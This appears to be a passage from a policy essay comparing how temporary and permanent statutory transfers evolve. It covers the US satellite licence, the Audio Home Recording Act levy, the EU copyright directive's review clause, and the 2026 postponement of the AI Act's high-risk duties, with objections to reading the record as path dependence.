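In the 1980s, American households out of range of a television mast began to buy satellite dishes. A satellite company that wanted to send them a distant station would have needed permission from the owner of every programme. In 1988, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Statutory License for Secondary Transmissions for Satellite Carriers*, Congress passed a statutory licence that let companies carry the stations for a set royalty. Congress limited the licence to six years because it expected ordinary bargaining to take over, then renewed it in 1994, 1999, 2004, 2010 and 2014.

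By 2019 the licence had well-organised supporters and opponents. Broadcasters wanted it to lapse, and so did the Copyright Office, which collects the royalties. In a letter to Congress, the Office called the licence "more ripe for expiration than ever", according to Next TV's *Copyright Office to Hill*. The satellite industry asked for a permanent licence. Its main argument, reported in Next TV's *SBCA Pushes Permanent STELAR Renewal*, was that cable companies had a similar, older licence with no expiry date, so satellite customers should not have to fear losing channels every five years.

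Congress gave each side something. U.S. Copyright Office's *Satellite Television Community Protection and Promotion Act of 2019* describes the result, which President Trump signed that December. The licence became permanent, but only for certain uses:

- stations that belong to no network;
- network stations sent to recreational vehicles and commercial trucks;
- network stations sent to local markets that lack one or more of the four main networks.

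To keep the licence, a satellite company must offer local stations in all 210 American television markets. The condition was aimed at DIRECTV, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Act and Communications Act Changes in 2019 Related to Television*.

A House committee ordered a study of how the old licence's expiry had affected the market, at the same time as Congress removed the deadline that would have made it act on the findings. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Study on the Impact of the Satellite Television Community Protection and Promotion* explains that the committee was worried that the licence gave a mature industry a "below-market incentive".

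The expiry date did not end the transfer in 31 years, but it gave opponents a regular occasion to demand changes, and the licence that survived is much narrower than the one that was due to lapse. The transfer survived even though the companies that paid for it, through lower royalties than they might have negotiated, could also lobby. Coate and Morris's model assumes that nobody lobbies for the losers, so this case suggests that adding a lobby for them may shrink a transfer without ending it.

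### A levy that technology left behind

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 had no expiry date. Record companies feared that digital tape recorders would let people make perfect copies of albums, while manufacturers feared lawsuits. Under the compromise, makers and importers pay 2% of the first sale price of digital audio recorders, within fixed limits, and 3% of that of blank digital media. Recorders must contain a system that blocks copies of copies. In return, copyright owners can't sue consumers for copying music at home with these devices. Record companies, performers, songwriters and music publishers share the money.

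The Act covered only devices designed or marketed mainly for copying music. The computer industry did not want to pay, so the definitions left out general-purpose computers, on which consumers then began to store music. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held in 1999 that the Rio was not a digital audio recorder under the Act, because it copied files from a computer's hard drive. The maker therefore owed nothing on a Rio sold for $200, compared with $4 on a digital tape recorder sold at the same price. In 2020 another appeals court reached a similar result for car stereos that copied CDs onto a built-in hard drive.

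Congress never updated the definitions, and the levy now brings in very little. Mahoney and Thelen call this kind of change drift. The recipients had little revenue to protect and, from the late 1990s, had better ways to earn money from digital music, such as licensing online shops.

Australia's 2026 levy could drift in the same way, because it excludes services that rely mainly on large language models. An expiry date would require Parliament to review that exclusion. In the American case, though, an expiry date would also have put consumers' protection from lawsuits at risk. The American levy and the protection were parts of one bargain, and either side could have used the deadline to reopen the part it disliked.

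### The argument over sunset clauses

Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar, defends temporary laws in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). Legislators often have to regulate a new technology before they know how the rules will work. A sunset clause makes them decide again on a set date, and an experimental law tries a rule for a limited time or on a limited group so that they can compare results. Ranchordás argues that a rule with a known end date can be more predictable than one the government may amend at any moment, in reply to critics who say temporary rules leave people unsure of the law. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) stresses that legislators who must vote twice will know more the second time.

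A sunset clause also means that supporters need a majority to keep the law, rather than opponents needing one to repeal it. Where many actors can block legislation, as in the US Congress or the EU, this probably matters more than any evaluation.

The main objection to expiry dates is that every renewal invites lobbying. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of temporary provisions in the American tax code, that they let politicians collect contributions repeatedly from the same beneficiaries. Suppose a scheme pays publishers 10 a year and the discount rate is 5%. A permanent scheme is worth 200 to them, and a five-year one about 43. If they were willing to spend the whole value on lobbying, they would spend 200 once or 43 every five years. Both have a present value of 200, so temporary laws need not increase total spending on lobbying. They do spread it over time, and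 every new group of politicians gets a share.

The example also shows when a sunset clause weakens Tullock's trap. If publishers believe that the law may end, they never stand to lose more than 43 when it lapses, and by the last day they stand to lose nothing. If they expect automatic renewal, they will value the scheme at nearly 200 and plan accordingly. After five renewals, satellite companies had good reason to expect another. Canada's tax credit for journalists may be creating the same expectation, since the government extended its higher rate at the first deadline.

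Legislators therefore need evidence when they vote on renewal. A law could require an independent evaluation a year before it expires, along with the data the evaluation needs. It could also let payments shrink gradually if legislators do nothing, so that a missed deadline doesn't close newsrooms overnight. Both rules would give opponents something to cite, although neither would stop lobbying.

### What the EU's review clause produced

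Australia's code had a review clause, and in late 2022 the Treasury, having reviewed the code's first year, judged it a success. Meta announced its exit about 15 months later. The contracts were still running during the review, so the Treasury could not observe what would happen when they ended.

The EU waited longer. Article 30 of the 2019 copyright directive requires the European Commission to review the directive and report on it, but no sooner than 7 June 2026. The Commission has cited that date as its reason for leaving wider questions until then. The article sets no deadline for the report, and nothing happens to the law if the report is late or critical. There was a case for waiting, since Poland, the last country to implement the directive, did so only in 2024.

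The Commission started its evaluation a little early. An official from its copyright unit said at an event in spring 2026 that it had formally begun, according to COMMUNIA (2026), a group that campaigns for wider access to knowledge. On 18 May the Commission asked for evidence on how the directive had worked and on possible "targeted measures" (European Commission, *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). Szczepanski (2026), in *Copyright*, an article for the news site Electron Libre, read this as a way to avoid reopening a text that legislators had adopted after a fierce battle, by evaluating the old directive and putting new rules, especially on generative AI, in a separate bill.

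The process has since given little attention to press publishers. In July, the European Commission (2026) replied to the Parliament that it was still preparing the review. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported that the autumn consultation covered AI, piracy of live events, payments to music performers, and research. No heading in the Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, names the publishers' right.

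National governments have looked at that right mainly as a model. In late 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, where the member states' governments meet, asked them what they had learned from Article 15, in order to find lessons for licensing content to AI companies (Council of the EU, 2025). Whether Article 15 was worth keeping got less attention than how to extend it.

By December 2026 the clause had led to consultations but no report. Initiative Urheberrecht expected the new bill in the first quarter of 2027, but the Commission's work programme now lists it for the second. Meanwhile, the number of governments asking for new rules rose from 11 on 17 November, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026), to 15 three days later. EU legislators therefore look likely to add AI rules to the directive before its evaluation is finished, which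 would be another case of layering.

### How the EU postponed parts of the AI Act

The same institutions moved much faster to delay parts of the AI Act. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June. The amending law is dated 8 July, less than eight months after the proposal and 25 days before the duties were due to apply.

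The amendment delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It did not move the copyright duties of companies that provide general-purpose models.

Legislators gave practical reasons for the delay. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, as were the national authorities that should supervise those companies. Applying the duties on time would have raised costs by more than legislators thought justified. Because anyone could check these problems, the delay looks like a correction. But the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* also presents it as part of a campaign, begun in 2024, to cut regulatory burdens on business, so legislators were already inclined to relax the rules.

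The Commission proposed that the duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can plan better around a fixed date, but legislators will have to act again if the standards are late a second time. The same law tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

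Nobody received money under the postponed rules. The people they protect, such as job applicants, are numerous and mostly unorganised, while the companies that bear the costs are organised. Under a payment scheme, by contrast, publishers would lose income as soon as a legislature suspended it. The comparison fits the view that paid beneficiaries slow down change, but it doesn't prove it, because the postponed duties had not yet started, and it is easier to postpone a rule than to withdraw one that people already rely on. An August deadline also forced a decision, whereas the copyright directive's review clause has none.

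A scheme that nobody defends is easy to change whether or not it is a good one, so the speed of a change does not show that it was right. If the high-risk rules would have prevented real harm, the people they would have protected had too little influence to make that case effectively.

### Objections to reading the record as path dependence

The table contains only seven schemes, and the discussion above covers at least six features. Six yes-or-no features would allow 64 combinations, so almost any explanation can be made to fit. Three of the schemes are also less than four years old, and may have changed little only because they have had less time than the German right had.

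The schemes are not independent either. The EU modelled its publishers' right on Germany's. Italy, Canada and New Zealand borrowed from Australia's code, and Belgium, Greece and Czechia then followed Italy, so the seven rows may amount to only three or four separate experiments. The schemes also share causes unrelated to institutions. Meta lost interest in news worldwide at about the same time, which undermined both the Australian and Canadian laws, even though Australia's relied on a minister's discretion and Canada's on a fixed test.

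A more serious objection is that repeated schemes may reflect a steady demand for help rather than lock-in. Colangelo believes that policymakers want to move money to publishers whether or not platforms have harmed them, and that they accuse platforms of free-riding to justify it. If so, each new law replaces the last because the demand remains, not because of the earlier law. France fits this explanation. Its publishers gave up their claim to a fee in 2013 in return for a fund from Google, so France had no national right to build on, yet in 2019 it became the first country to adopt the EU right. Californian and Canadian legislators both ended up expanding wage subsidies, although only Canada had already passed a payment law.

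Publishers' steady demand for help explains why they keep getting it, but it is less useful for explaining what form the help takes. Colangelo points out that television also took advertising from newspapers and drew on their reporting, yet nobody proposed that broadcasters should compensate them. Publishers surely wanted money then too. Steady demand also doesn't explain why Australia kept the code's private contracts when a tax would have raised money too, or why the EU chose an exclusive right although its own advisers had suggested a legal presumption.

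American pressure, platform lobbying and imitation could also partly explain those choices. The EU, for instance, may have copied Germany's publishers' right mainly because a draft already existed. Copying a draft is a mild kind of path dependence, since it saves effort without making other options harder to adopt. The evidence for the stronger kind is best where a later legislature could no longer choose freely, as with national parliaments under Article 15, and weakest where it merely chose a familiar option.
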